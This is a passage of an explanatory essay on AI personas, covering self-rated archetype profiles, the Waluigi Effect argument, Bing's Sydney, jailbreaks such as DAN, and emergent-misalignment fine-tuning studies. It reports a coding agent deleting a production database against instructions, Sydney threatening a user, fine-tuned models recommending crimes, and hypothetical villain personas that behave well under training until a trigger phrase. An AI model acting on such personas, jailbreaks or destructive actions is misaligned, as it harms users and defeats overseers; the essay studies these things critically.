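| Dangerous | 8 | −0.42 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Arrogant | 20 | −0.30 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

$$\text{Hero} = 0.7(0.42) + 0.7(0.30) + 0.1(-0.42) + 0.1(-0.30) \approx 0.43$$

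$$\text{Demon} = -0.1(0.42) - 0.1(0.30) + 0.7(-0.42) + 0.7(-0.30) \approx -0.58$$

The negative Demon score means Angel, so this model describes itself as an Angel and a Hero. The share of the profile that each direction explains is its squared score divided by the sum of the squared adjusted ratings, which is about 0.533. Hero explains 35% and Angel 62%. Real scores are larger because they add up 464 products instead of four.

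#### What the models reported

Nearly all the commercial models described themselves as Heroes and Angels. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 3.9 on the Hero direction and GPT 5.0 about 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 4.1 both scored about 4.4 on the Angel direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close to neutral on both. Many of the open models had weak profiles, and some leaned towards Fool or Demon.

The researchers also measured how closely the traits in each model's ratings combine the way fictional characters' traits do. They predicted each rating from the model's other 463, using the relationships between traits in the characters, then correlated the predictions with the model's actual answers. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means no match.

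| Model | Strongest directions and share explained | Consistency | Nearest characters include |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.0 | Angel 36.4%, Hero 21.6% | 0.87 | Data, Janet, Vision |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hero 29.8%, Angel 28.2% | 0.85 | Ariadne, Ellie Sattler |
| Grok 4 | Hero 30.2%, Angel 15.3% | 0.79 | Janet, Geordi La Forge, Lucius Fox |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Demon 11.3%, Fool 11.1% | 0.49 | Theon Greyjoy, Macbeth, Cypher |
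| Llama 4 | Brute 1.7%, Fool 0.8% | 0.08 | Benvolio, Lambert |

Data is the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and Janet is the artificial assistant in *The Good Place* who knows everything and fetches whatever people ask for. Both are believable matches for a chatbot, but the matches may partly reflect that models describe themselves as software, since nearly all of those compared on this trait rated themselves as extremely "high-tech".

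Llama 4's matches mean very little. It rated itself as both kind and traitorous, and its consistency score was close to what random answers would give. The search always returns the nearest character, however bad the fit.

### What self-ratings can establish

The prompt instructed models to rate their actual behaviour, not their ideal behaviour. But a model has no record of its ordinary conversations. It was pretrained on text about chatbots, and its post-training rewarded modest, cooperative and competent answers, including answers about itself. A model could learn to describe itself as an Angel without learning to behave like one. Prama and colleagues make much the same point, calling the ratings products of the same training that shapes the behaviour.

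They give examples of the gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Models rate themselves as knowledgeable, yet lawyers have submitted court filings with cases that chatbots invented. In April 2026 the founder of a software company reported that a coding agent running on Claude had deleted the company's entire production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless a user asked. These incidents show that a model can describe itself favorably and still fail seriously. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the times the model behaved as described.

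The study is also inconsistent about temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The data collection section gives a temperature of 1.0 for every rating, but the results section gives 0 for the commercial models, which nearly removes the randomness. The difference could matter a good deal because the study collected only one answer for each trait.

The researchers list DeepSeek V3 among the open models when they introduce their sample, but among the closed ones in the results. Its consistency score was 0.77, while the highest score among the other open models was 0.49. If DeepSeek V3 is counted as open, the divide between open and closed models becomes less sharp. Size or post-training would then be a more natural explanation for the difference in scores than whether a company publishes its model's parameters.

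The order of the traits may also be a problem. The protocol used one request for each pair, so each pair appeared in only one order. If a weak model tended to give high numbers whatever the question, its profile would depend on which word happened to be on the right. In the toy example, a model that answered 70 every time would score 0.32 for Hero and 0.24 for Demon from this bias alone. The full list mixes the directions of its traits, so some of the bias should cancel out, but showing each pair in both orders would have been an easy check.

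The size of a profile is also misleading. GPT 5.0 had a more extreme profile than any of the 2,000 characters in the reference set. The quiz's 72 million ratings come to an average of about 78 per character for each trait, and averaging ratings from people who disagree moves the score toward the middle. GPT 5.0 gave only one answer per trait, so its scores were not moderated in this way.

Measurements of personas don't always hold for other models or prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, studied prompts that assign a model an attribute such as a high tolerance for risk. They learned how training changed the effect of each of 57 attributes, then tested whether the pattern held for other models and prompts. Patterns from one model did little to predict those of another. When the prompts were reworded, relearning the pattern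 gave better predictions than rescaling the old one in all six model pairs tested. The study used small models and assigned personas, so the result doesn't apply directly to the Assistant, but it is a reason to test several wordings before concluding that GPT 5.0 resembles Data.

### Traits, role labels and plots

None of these maps records a character's function in a plot. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured traits. Lu and colleagues used role labels, such as "trickster" or "saboteur", but the model only answered questions in that character's voice. One question was what the character thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Propp's false hero does this, but no one in the exchange had done any work for the character to claim.

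The quiz behind Archetypometrics includes a few pairs about a character's place in a story, such as protagonist and antagonist, or main character and side character, but these can have only a small effect on the scores because there are 464 pairs in total. By contrast, Jahan and colleagues could group characters by their functions alone because people had already marked who did what in each tale.

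The characters nearest to the models show that a character can have a Hero's traits without being the hero of the story. Grok 4 had the largest share of Hero among the models in the table, and one of its closest matches was Lucius Fox, who supplies Batman with his equipment. Fox is a donor by Propp's definitions. Janet, who is close to both Grok 4 and GPT 5.0, often does what Propp's helpers do. Both characters count as Heroes in the quiz because they are capable and purposeful. An Assistant with a Hero's traits could likewise be a helper in its conversations, and its score would not predict whether it stays loyal.

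The same problem affects "The Robber Bridegroom". The suitor is rich, charming and determined, so he would probably score as a Hero as well as a Demon. The old housekeeper who saves the heroine in several variants might look weak and humble, which are traits of a Fool and an Angel. If a chatbot reported the same profile, a reader could not tell from the scores that it was about to betray its employer, as she does.

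Researchers could look for plot roles inside models with the methods they already use for traits. They could write stories about a kind helper, a kind opponent, a cruel helper and a cruel opponent, then average the model's activations for each type of character. Comparing helpers with opponents while keeping kindness equal would show whether the model represents role separately from kindness. Comparing kind characters with cruel ones would recover the trait. If the first comparison produced a usable feature, researchers could check whether it was active during the Assistant's replies.

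Such a test would also have to account for how characters appear to change over a story. A quiz rating describes the whole character at once, but someone who rated the robber bridegroom during the courtship would give him a very different profile from someone who had seen the buckets of blood. Lu and colleagues can track a model's activations from one reply to the next, but a change could mean either that the persona has changed or that an existing persona is no longer disguised.

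## The argument that stories make opposite personas likely

The best-known argument that stories make a chatbot likely to turn nasty comes from *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which Cleo Nardo published in March 2023, a few weeks after the trouble with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The argument relies mostly on the idea that a nasty character can pretend to be nice.

Nardo uses "the Waluigi effect" to mean that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. The name comes from the Mario games, in which Waluigi is the arch-rival of Mario's brother Luigi and wears Luigi's L upside down on his cap. In Nardo's usage, a "luigi" is a character who is what he seems, and a "waluigi" is the opposite character pretending to be the luigi.

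*Waluigi Effect* (2023), a wiki entry last edited by Steven Byrnes, defines the effect more loosely as users being able to easily prompt a chatbot to switch to a diametrically opposite personality, which anyone with a chatbot can check. Nardo claims that training makes the opposite personality easier to elicit, so testing his version requires comparing the same model before and after training. One commenter on Nardo's post found this version bizarre. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to be nice, which presumably made nastiness harder to elicit, and people then found it more remarkable when somebody managed it. The effect might therefore be that people pay more attention to nastiness, not that it is easier to elicit.

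Nardo offers three explanations and regards them as one explanation stated in three ways. But they need different premises, so they are easier to assess separately.

### Rules and the people who break them

One explanation is that rules exist to be broken:

1. In the training text, a rule tends to appear near examples of people breaking it.
2. Models learn this pattern and extend it to new rules.
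3. Telling a chatbot never to do something therefore makes it likelier to do it.

Nardo imagines a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. A reader who found this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob lives under a dictatorship that controls what people eat for breakfast, and that he will have joined the resistance by the end. The same pattern appears outside fiction. For example, a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them.

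This is plausible for odd rules and less so for ordinary ones. A recipe that warns against overmixing the batter rarely goes on to describe someone overmixing it. Nardo makes a related argument about excessive praise: if a prompt gives a character an IQ of 9,000, a model should infer that the text is fiction, where geniuses often make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is completely true does not help, because a novelist could have written that too. By the same reasoning, a strange or overemphatic prohibition should be riskier than a dull one. That prediction is testable, but it depends on the model's guess about genre, not on any particular plot.

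The third step also doesn't specify who breaks the rule. The pink elephant rule makes it more likely that some user will mention elephants, but hardly more likely that the moderator will. A rule against explaining how to build a bomb might likewise lead a model to predict a *user* who asks. One commenter pointed out that text about chatbots has a stock scene in which the user asks for something inappropriate and the chatbot declines.

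Folktales suit the argument better, but their rule-breaker is usually the hero or a relative, who meets misfortune but doesn't become wicked. Nardo similarly concedes that this kind of waluigi is more criminal or rebellious than evil. If the explanation works, it predicts an Assistant that disobeys but may keep much the same values, rather than one that flips to the opposite persona.

### The cost of describing an opposite

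Another explanation has nothing to do with plot. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, each with a number. ChatGPT might be polite (+0.8), politically liberal (+0.4), racist (−0.7), smart (+0.3) and deceitful (−0.2). Concepts such as politeness are very complicated, while the numbers are simple. Training has to do a lot of work to pick out this character, but after that, only the signs need to change to produce its opposite. In symbols,

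$$K(\text{waluigi} \mid \text{luigi}) \ll K(\text{waluigi})$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Nardo thinks a better measure would be $-\log_2 P(\text{character})$, where $P$ is the probability that the model gives the character. On this measure, a one-in-a-million character costs about 20 bits.

Research on persona features gives this some support, since the evil feature with its sign reversed points towards harmlessness. But the opposite of a whole character is much less clear. Nardo's five signs allow $2^5 = 32$ characters, and the only one that is ChatGPT's opposite in every respect is slightly stupid. Storytellers tend to reverse fewer traits, because a stupid villain is not much of a threat. A commenter made this point about the "evil twin" of popular fiction, who differs from the original in one key respect. The opposite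 of the Assistant in a model's activations is not necessarily a villain either, since the far end of the Assistant Axis includes bohemians and bards.

Describing an opposite may also have taken few tokens before any training. Another commenter counted two tokens in a prompt for the traits of Captain Picard from *Star Trek* and only one more to make him evil. A user can therefore get an evil Picard without anyone first training a good Picard.

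More importantly, a short description makes a character easy to request, but it doesn't make the character likely to appear unasked. For example, "Picard, but left-handed" is a short description, but that doesn't make a left-handed Picard likely to appear. The explanation gives some reason to think that a determined user can get the opposite persona, but no reason to think that a model will switch to it while helping someone with a spreadsheet.

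### Antagonists and impostors

The explanation closest to folktales is that plots pair a protagonist with an antagonist who has the opposite traits. A model given text about a kind hero should therefore predict that a cruel character will appear. Nardo's example is Cruella de Vil in *101 Dalmatians*.

Cruella, however, is a different person from the couple she opposes, who still love dogs at the end of the film. Propp's villains are normally separate characters from his heroes too. A contrast between two characters does not imply that either will change, so the argument also needs the premise that the antagonist will speak in the protagonist's lines.

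A chatbot conversation has a second speaker, the user. If a kind Assistant makes an antagonist more likely, the antagonist would most obviously appear in the user's next message. The model might then give high probability to some very unpleasant user messages, but nobody would see them because the software normally stops generating text when the Assistant's turn ends.

The disguised villain and the false hero fit much better, since in both cases the good conduct and the bad belong to one character. *Waluigi Effect* accordingly names the "Evil All Along" plot as one cause. On this version, it hardly matters how many stories contain a villain. What matters is how often a character who seems helpful turns out to be one:

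$$P(\text{villain} \mid \text{character has seemed helpful so far})$$

False heroes were very rare in the Russian tales that Jahan and colleagues used. Some of the villains there presumably use disguises, though, so counting only false heroes underestimates the number of impostors. Modern thrillers may have many more. Without a count from the training text, it's hard to say whether the probability is nearer 1% or 20%.

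Several people in the discussion of Nardo's post thought that characters turn good less easily than they turn bad. When one of them asked for three stories in which a bad protagonist ends up good, another commenter offered six, including *Megamind* and *Despicable Me*, and counted four whose protagonists adopt a child. The commenter withdrew the sixth story because its protagonist was an unsuitable role model for an AI.

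A villain's conversion to good usually takes up much of a story, whereas a single line can expose a disguised villain. If models have learned this difference, they should turn bad more abruptly than they turn good. This prediction depends on story structure, unlike the argument about short descriptions.

### Does the villain always come out?

Nardo went further and conjectured that waluigis are "attractor states", so that a long enough conversation will end in one and stay there. Nardo argued that good behaviour never rules out a disguised villain, who can do anything a sincere character does, but one openly villainous act permanently rules out the sincere character.

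Some invented numbers help here. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to the Assistant being a disguised villain and 90% to its being sincere. On each turn, the villain has a 5% chance of doing something revealing. The sincere character has a 0.1% chance of doing something that looks the same. After ten good turns, the probability of a villain is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.1 \times 0.95^{10} + 0.9 \times 0.999^{10}} \approx \frac{0.0599}{0.0599 + 0.8910} \approx 6.3\%$$

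If the next turn contains a revealing act, this becomes

$$\frac{0.0599 \times 0.05}{0.0599 \times 0.05 + 0.8910 \times 0.001} \approx 77\%$$

The same calculation for longer conversations gives:

| Good turns so far | Probability of a villain | After one revealing act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 3.5% |

Nardo is right that the evidence is lopsided. One revealing act multiplies the odds of a villain by 50, and it takes about 78 good turns to cancel it. But good behaviour is also evidence, because a villain is slightly less likely to produce it. After 100 good turns, an ideal predictor would treat one bad act as a probable slip.

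Nor is there any overall drift towards the villain. At the start of the conversation, there is a 99.41% chance that the next turn is good, which lowers the villain's probability to 9.56%, and a 0.59% chance that it is revealing, which raises it to 84.7%. The average is

$$0.9941 \times 9.56\% + 0.0059 \times 84.7\% \approx 10\%$$

which is where it started. This holds on every turn for an ideal predictor that writes the conversation by sampling from its own predictions. The rises are large and rare, the falls are small and common, and they balance.

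A commenter raised this objection with a simpler example. In it, a luigi always writes "A", a waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and each is 50% likely at the start. The chance of a "B" ever appearing never exceeds 50%, however long the text becomes. Nardo later agreed that the original argument was "sloppy".

How strongly later turns count as evidence after a revealing act depends on how villains behave once exposed. Suppose they drop the pretence and behave badly on 95% of later turns. After ten good turns and one bad one, the villain's probability is 77%. A second bad turn would raise it to almost 100%, but a good turn would lower it to 14%. An apology straight after a threat would then be strong evidence for the sincere character. If villains can resume the pretence, the apology would be much weaker evidence.

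Actual models are not ideal predictors, but they do seem to weigh this kind of evidence in a roughly similar way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put up to 128 question-and-answer examples into a model's prompt, with answers that suited a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same way. The probability changed slowly at first, then rose sharply and levelled off. A formula based on Bayes' rule fitted this well:

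$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ reflects how likely the persona was to begin with, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. In the main experiments, which used Llama 3.1 8B, the formula's predictions for settings left out of the fitting correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98.

The exponent is below 1, so 100 examples count for less than ten times as much as ten. If good turns add up in the same way, a long record of good behaviour protects the Assistant less than the table suggests. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, 100 good turns would count as only ten, leaving the villain at about 6% instead of 0.07%. But all the examples in each of these prompts favoured the same persona, so we can't infer from these results what a single bad act does after many good ones.

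### Forgetting the good turns

The best reply on Nardo's behalf is that a model can take only a limited amount of text into account, its *context window*. When the conversation outgrows the window, the earliest turns drop out and stop counting as evidence, so the villain's probability cannot keep falling. In the example with "A" and "B", if the window holds ten letters, the waluigi's probability never goes below 1 in 1,025. If a waluigi that has written "B" once keeps writing it forever, the model will eventually get stuck in that role.

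*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, a follow-up that Nardo published later in March 2023, contains a toy model of this. Apart from padding, every token is either friendly or unfriendly, and a villain always adds an unfriendly token if the context window already contains one. Whatever the starting text, the window ends up full of unfriendly tokens.

"Eventually" may be a long time, though. Suppose the villain is the one from the earlier calculation and the sincere character never slips. With a window of ten turns, the villain's probability settles at 6.2%, so the chance of a revealing act is about 0.3% per turn and 96% within 1,000 turns. With unlimited memory, the chance of a revealing act ever occurring could not exceed 10%. With a window of 200 turns, the average wait for one would be about five million turns. Forgetting is therefore a serious problem for a model with a tiny window but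 negligible for one that can hold an ordinary conversation in full, unless good turns count for much less than they should.

One participant in the discussion doubted that forgetting was the main cause, because flips seemed to happen well before the context window was full. Nardo replied that a waluigi could appear at any time, and that the limited window was needed only to explain why it would stay.

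The villain might not stay, however. Revealing acts drop out of the context window as well, so the villain remains only if it keeps producing new ones. Developers can also keep a description of an honest Assistant in the window however long the conversation gets. Language models ordinarily give every token some probability, so a return to good behaviour is always possible. When one commenter had ChatGPT continue a story about a character called VAUNT, the character frequently took over the world by force but then became benevolent about half the time.

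Nardo withdrew the claim that the change was inevitable and noted that a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating "the dog and the dog and" forever. According to *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, waluigis are not the most likely way for a model to get stuck.

### Villains who pass every test

Human raters in post-training give low scores to villainous replies, but Nardo argued that this would not help, since a villain who knows that the raters are watching will give good replies and survive. Nardo concluded that this kind of training is "irreparably inadequate" for making AI safe.

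This does not work for the villain in the example, who has a 5% chance of a revealing act on each turn and so only about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 turns of training without one. Nardo accepted this in the discussion, and suggested that the remaining villains are those who wait for a particular phrase. Until somebody uses the phrase, such a villain behaves exactly like the sincere character, so good turns don't help tell them apart and the probability stays at 10%.

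One commenter replied that many absurd characters would also survive training. Training would not remove a character who is helpful throughout and then begins to "rant about toaster ovens", yet nobody worries about that one. For a character to be a concern, there must also be some reason for the model to assign it a noticeable probability in the first place.

Stories could supply that reason for patient villains, since fiction has many of them and very few characters who are secretly obsessed with toaster ovens. This is probably where story structure matters most to Nardo's case. The case therefore depends on how often apparently helpful characters in the training text turn out to be villains, which nobody has counted.

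### A formal model of the effect

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a theorem that they call "Waluigi emergence". They treat a model's output distribution $P$ as a blend of component distributions, which they think of as personas:

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}, \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = 1$$

Here $o$ is a possible output, $\beta_i$ is the weight of component $i$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under the theorem's conditions, if the weight of a helpful component, Luigi, goes up while the overall distribution hardly changes, the weight of some component that pulls against Luigi must go up too.

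As a toy example, suppose that the helpful component raises the output by 1 per unit of weight, a hostile component lowers it by 1, and a neutral one has no effect. Developers raise the helpful weight by 0.10 but allow the output to rise by only 0.04. The hostile weight then has to rise by at least 0.06 to keep the output within that limit, and the neutral weight has to fall by at least 0.16 to keep the total weight at 1.

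The output has still moved towards helpfulness, so a larger hostile weight does not mean more hostile behaviour. The hostile weight rises only because the change is limited to 0.04. If the developers allow a change of 0.10, the hostile weight need not rise. Even with the limit, a second helpful component could lose weight instead, but the simplest version of the theorem assumes that no helpful component does.

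Lee and colleagues justify the limit by pointing out that developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour during fine-tuning. But the purpose of post-training is to change behaviour, so the theorem is more relevant to a small adjustment of a finished model than to the making of the Assistant.

The blend also differs from a disguised villain, because every component affects every output at once, whereas in the Bayesian example only one character is speaking and evidence gradually shows which. The model doesn't involve stories either. Lee and colleagues say that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are only heuristic names for components, which need not match any persona that researchers could find inside a trained model.

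They also prove that bringing out a hostile component and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful one alone, because it gives developers another direction in which to adjust the model. The comparison does not account for the downsides of bringing out the hostile component, so it is not yet a good reason to train one on purpose.

### Sydney

Nardo's main evidence for the collapse came from Bing's chatbot (internal name Sydney). In transcripts that users posted in February 2023, Nardo saw the chatbot switch from polite to rude but never back, a pattern that an attractor would explain.

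The way people chose the transcripts would too. If a chatbot has a million conversations and one in 10,000 turns hostile, there will be 100 alarming transcripts to post, and few people will post the other 999,900. A chatbot that was rude and then recovered also makes a less exciting screenshot. Some of the screenshots may have been fake, and *Waluigi Effect* describes one set as "purported".

Users' behaviour matters too. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, a blog post about the chatbot, describes how the writer Ben Thompson antagonised it until it told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him, report him and forget him. An offended person might talk this way, so a hidden villain isn't needed to explain it. The blog post's explanation is that a model's behaviour changes as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. Nardo singled out a transcript of an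 argument about when the film *Avatar* was showing. One commenter noted that the user in that transcript never tried to bring the chatbot back to being helpful, and found other cases in which Bing did return to normal, though not immediately.

People outside Microsoft also did not know how the company had trained the chatbot. Nardo suspected that training with human raters had made it worse, while others in the discussion thought it might have had little or no such training. If the others were right, Sydney could not be an example of training that produced the opposite of what it was meant to produce.

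Nardo's other evidence was *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developers' rules. The most famous at the time told ChatGPT to become DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Nardo wrote a jailbreak in which rebels free a prisoner called Chad McCool from a tyranny run by OpenAI. It worked, which suggests that a user can draw out a different persona by supplying a suitable plot. But because the user wrote the plot, this doesn't show that the Assistant tends to rebel on its own.

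When a commenter tried the prompt, Chad explained how to hotwire a car, then added that doing so was illegal and that the fight for freedom must stay within ethical bounds. He refused the next forbidden request. Nardo suggested to another commenter, who had seen the same thing, that the refusal might come from a deceptive waluigi. If a villain could either confess or refuse, neither response is much evidence that the character is a villain, unless someone specifies beforehand how often a villain would do each.

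## Experiments in which a model's character flips

Much of Nardo's evidence came from conversations in which the user was hostile or had written the plot. Since 2025, researchers have used a cleaner method: they train a model on something narrow, then ask it about unrelated subjects to see what sort of character it takes on. Some of these characters look like the Assistant's opposite, though a character can be opposite in more than one way.

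### Full reversal, moral reversal and drift

Suppose the Assistant is kind, honest, competent and orderly. Its character can flip in two ways. In a *full reversal*, it becomes cruel, deceitful, incompetent and chaotic. In a *moral reversal*, it becomes cruel and deceitful but stays competent and orderly, like the evil twins of popular fiction. In *drift*, which is not a flip, it moves to an unrelated persona, such as a Victorian naturalist, who may be just as kind.

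A researcher with trait ratings from before and after the change could tell these apart by calculating cosine similarity separately for moral traits and for all the others:

| Change | Similarity of moral traits | Similarity of other traits |
|---|---|---|
| Full reversal | Near −1 | Near −1 |
| Moral reversal | Near −1 | Near 1 |
| Drift | Around 0 or above | Well below 1 |

Nardo's argument about reversed signs predicts that a model's whole character will reverse, while stories favour a moral reversal. Even a single trait can be hard to reverse without side effects. *Personality Vector* (2025) describes isolating the parameter changes that give a model a trait, such as extraversion, and subtracting them from the original model. The model's score on a personality questionnaire moved in the opposite direction, as expected, but its answers also began to include disclaimers about being an AI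 without feelings, apparently because the subtraction had damaged its general ability to converse.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes the users had not asked for. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

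How often the model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Even on the selected questions, four in five answers were not misaligned, so the model did not consistently act as a villain.

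Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave an innocent reason for it, such as a course on computer security. Most of the misbehaviour disappeared. So the code alone did not cause it, and what the code implied about its writer seems to have mattered.

Trait similarity predicts this result, because sabotaging code suggests a malicious character. Someone who expected post-training to hold would have predicted a polite Assistant that writes bad code. Folktale roles give a less definite prediction. A programmer who hides a flaw in the work is a false helper, so a betrayal should follow, but a false helper should also keep up the pretence until the plot exposes him. This model instead recommended crimes to strangers who had only asked it a question.

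### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect well beyond code. OpenAI researchers trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

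The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model that was rewarded for giving bad answers but was not shown any sample answers. A reward carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training draws on something the model had already learned.

To find out what that was, they looked for features that fine-tuning had made more active:

1. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites an activation $\mathbf{h}$ as a sum of a few features from a very large stock:

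$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Most of the $f_i$ are zero. There were 2.1 million features, learned from pretraining text.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions and ranked the features by how much their activity had increased.
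3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and looked for ones that made it misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction to see whether the models improved.
5. They read the texts on which the best ten features were most active.

The strongest feature was *toxic persona*. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Its activity separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. In pretraining text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts in which users ask a chatbot to adopt a persona and ignore its rules.

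Four of the other nine features relate to fiction, including sarcasm in fiction and conflict in fan fiction, but they describe kinds of writing or a speaker's tone. None corresponds to a plot event such as a false hero's exposure. In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues found a closer match when they repeated the search on a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. This feature represents conversations in which one character deceives another, which is an act like Propp's trickery rather than a trait like toxicity. Adding it made GPT-4o more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed.

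#### A villain or a comedian

Several of the ten features concern sarcasm, which makes the change harder to classify. A sarcastic adviser who recommends robbing a bank doesn't mean it. If the model has become that kind of adviser, it may have started joking without reversing its values, although the advice would be just as harmful to a user who followed it.

Models trained on cartoonishly wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor, gave more absurd answers and had a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction than models trained on subtly wrong advice. The models trained on subtly wrong advice joked less and were slightly more misaligned overall, so they are better candidates for a moral reversal. Steering with the toxic persona feature also fits a moral reversal, because it led to more illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors.

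#### "Bad boy" and "AntiGPT"

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In the original o3-mini, this reasoning often included a reminder that the model was answering as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, the reasoning sometimes referred instead to a "bad boy" persona, an "edgy" persona, DAN or "AntiGPT".

AntiGPT is explicitly named as an opposite, and its appearance is some evidence that models organise characters partly by opposition. But the name doesn't come from a folktale. DAN came from prompts that people shared online, and AntiGPT probably did too, so text about chatbots explains these names better than Propp's work on folktales does.

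#### A test of Nardo's main claim

Wang and colleagues also used bad advice to train two versions of GPT-4o, the ordinary one and one that had never been through safety training. If Nardo is right that good training makes the opposite persona easier to elicit, the bad advice should have misaligned the version without safety training less, but it misaligned the two about equally. In the experiments with rewards, the version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than the ordinary version. These results go against Nardo's claim, though they test only part of what developers teach the Assistant, because both versions without safety training had still learned to be helpful.

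The change was also reversible. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This suggests that the Assistant remained easy to recover, but it doesn't rule out a villain who persists within one chat, because retraining is a much stronger intervention than conversation.

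### Is it really one evil persona?

Several studies from 2026 support the idea that misalignment uses something the model already had before fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5 14B process the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences lay along largely the same few directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models, and adding a single feature could raise misalignment to 62%.

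In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have done more than keep the effects of that training from spreading. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the effect of innocent requests in this model. Training on insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and training on the same code requested for an educational purpose led to 4.5% to 8.0%.

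#### Models that misjudge themselves

If fine-tuning selected a single malicious character, that character should describe itself consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this with six versions of Qwen2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of bad data. Each version was asked whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned AI every time, but they still gave harmful answers. In ten attempts, the insecure code version gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the test questions, the legal version to 92% and the security version to 97%.

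The version trained on insecure code also rarely recognised its own harmful answers. Given one of its own answers and an alternative, it picked out its own 14% of the time when that answer was harmful and 97% of the time when it was harmless.

The model resembles the false hero in claiming a merit it lacks, but the false hero knows what he did, and these results don't show that the model is aware of its behaviour. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that harmful behaviour and self-description lay along nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Fine-tuning may have changed the behaviour and left much of the self-description from post-training in place. The catalogue also doesn't explain why bad legal advice should produce a false hero and bad financial advice a candid villain.

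In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) found further signs that the new character is not a well-formed villain. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and had each answer a morality questionnaire while playing 100 different ordinary people, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas. The share of GPT-4o's answers at the extreme ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. Training on secure code raised it to 48%. After the insecure-code training, GPT-4o's answers in the same role also became less stable. Costa and Vicente conclude that this training partly damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

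When the models answered as themselves, most of the misaligned ones still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models rated them low when told to play a toxic character. The questionnaire therefore did not show a reversal of moral traits. General knowledge did hold up, as a moral reversal would predict, and none of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad test of academic subjects.

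#### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona explanation most directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give its most evil answers to the closest questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed.

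They then told four original models to act evil and repeated the measurement. The average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning those models on insecure code. Li and colleagues conclude that misalignment spreads outward from the training data rather than switching the model to a general evil persona.

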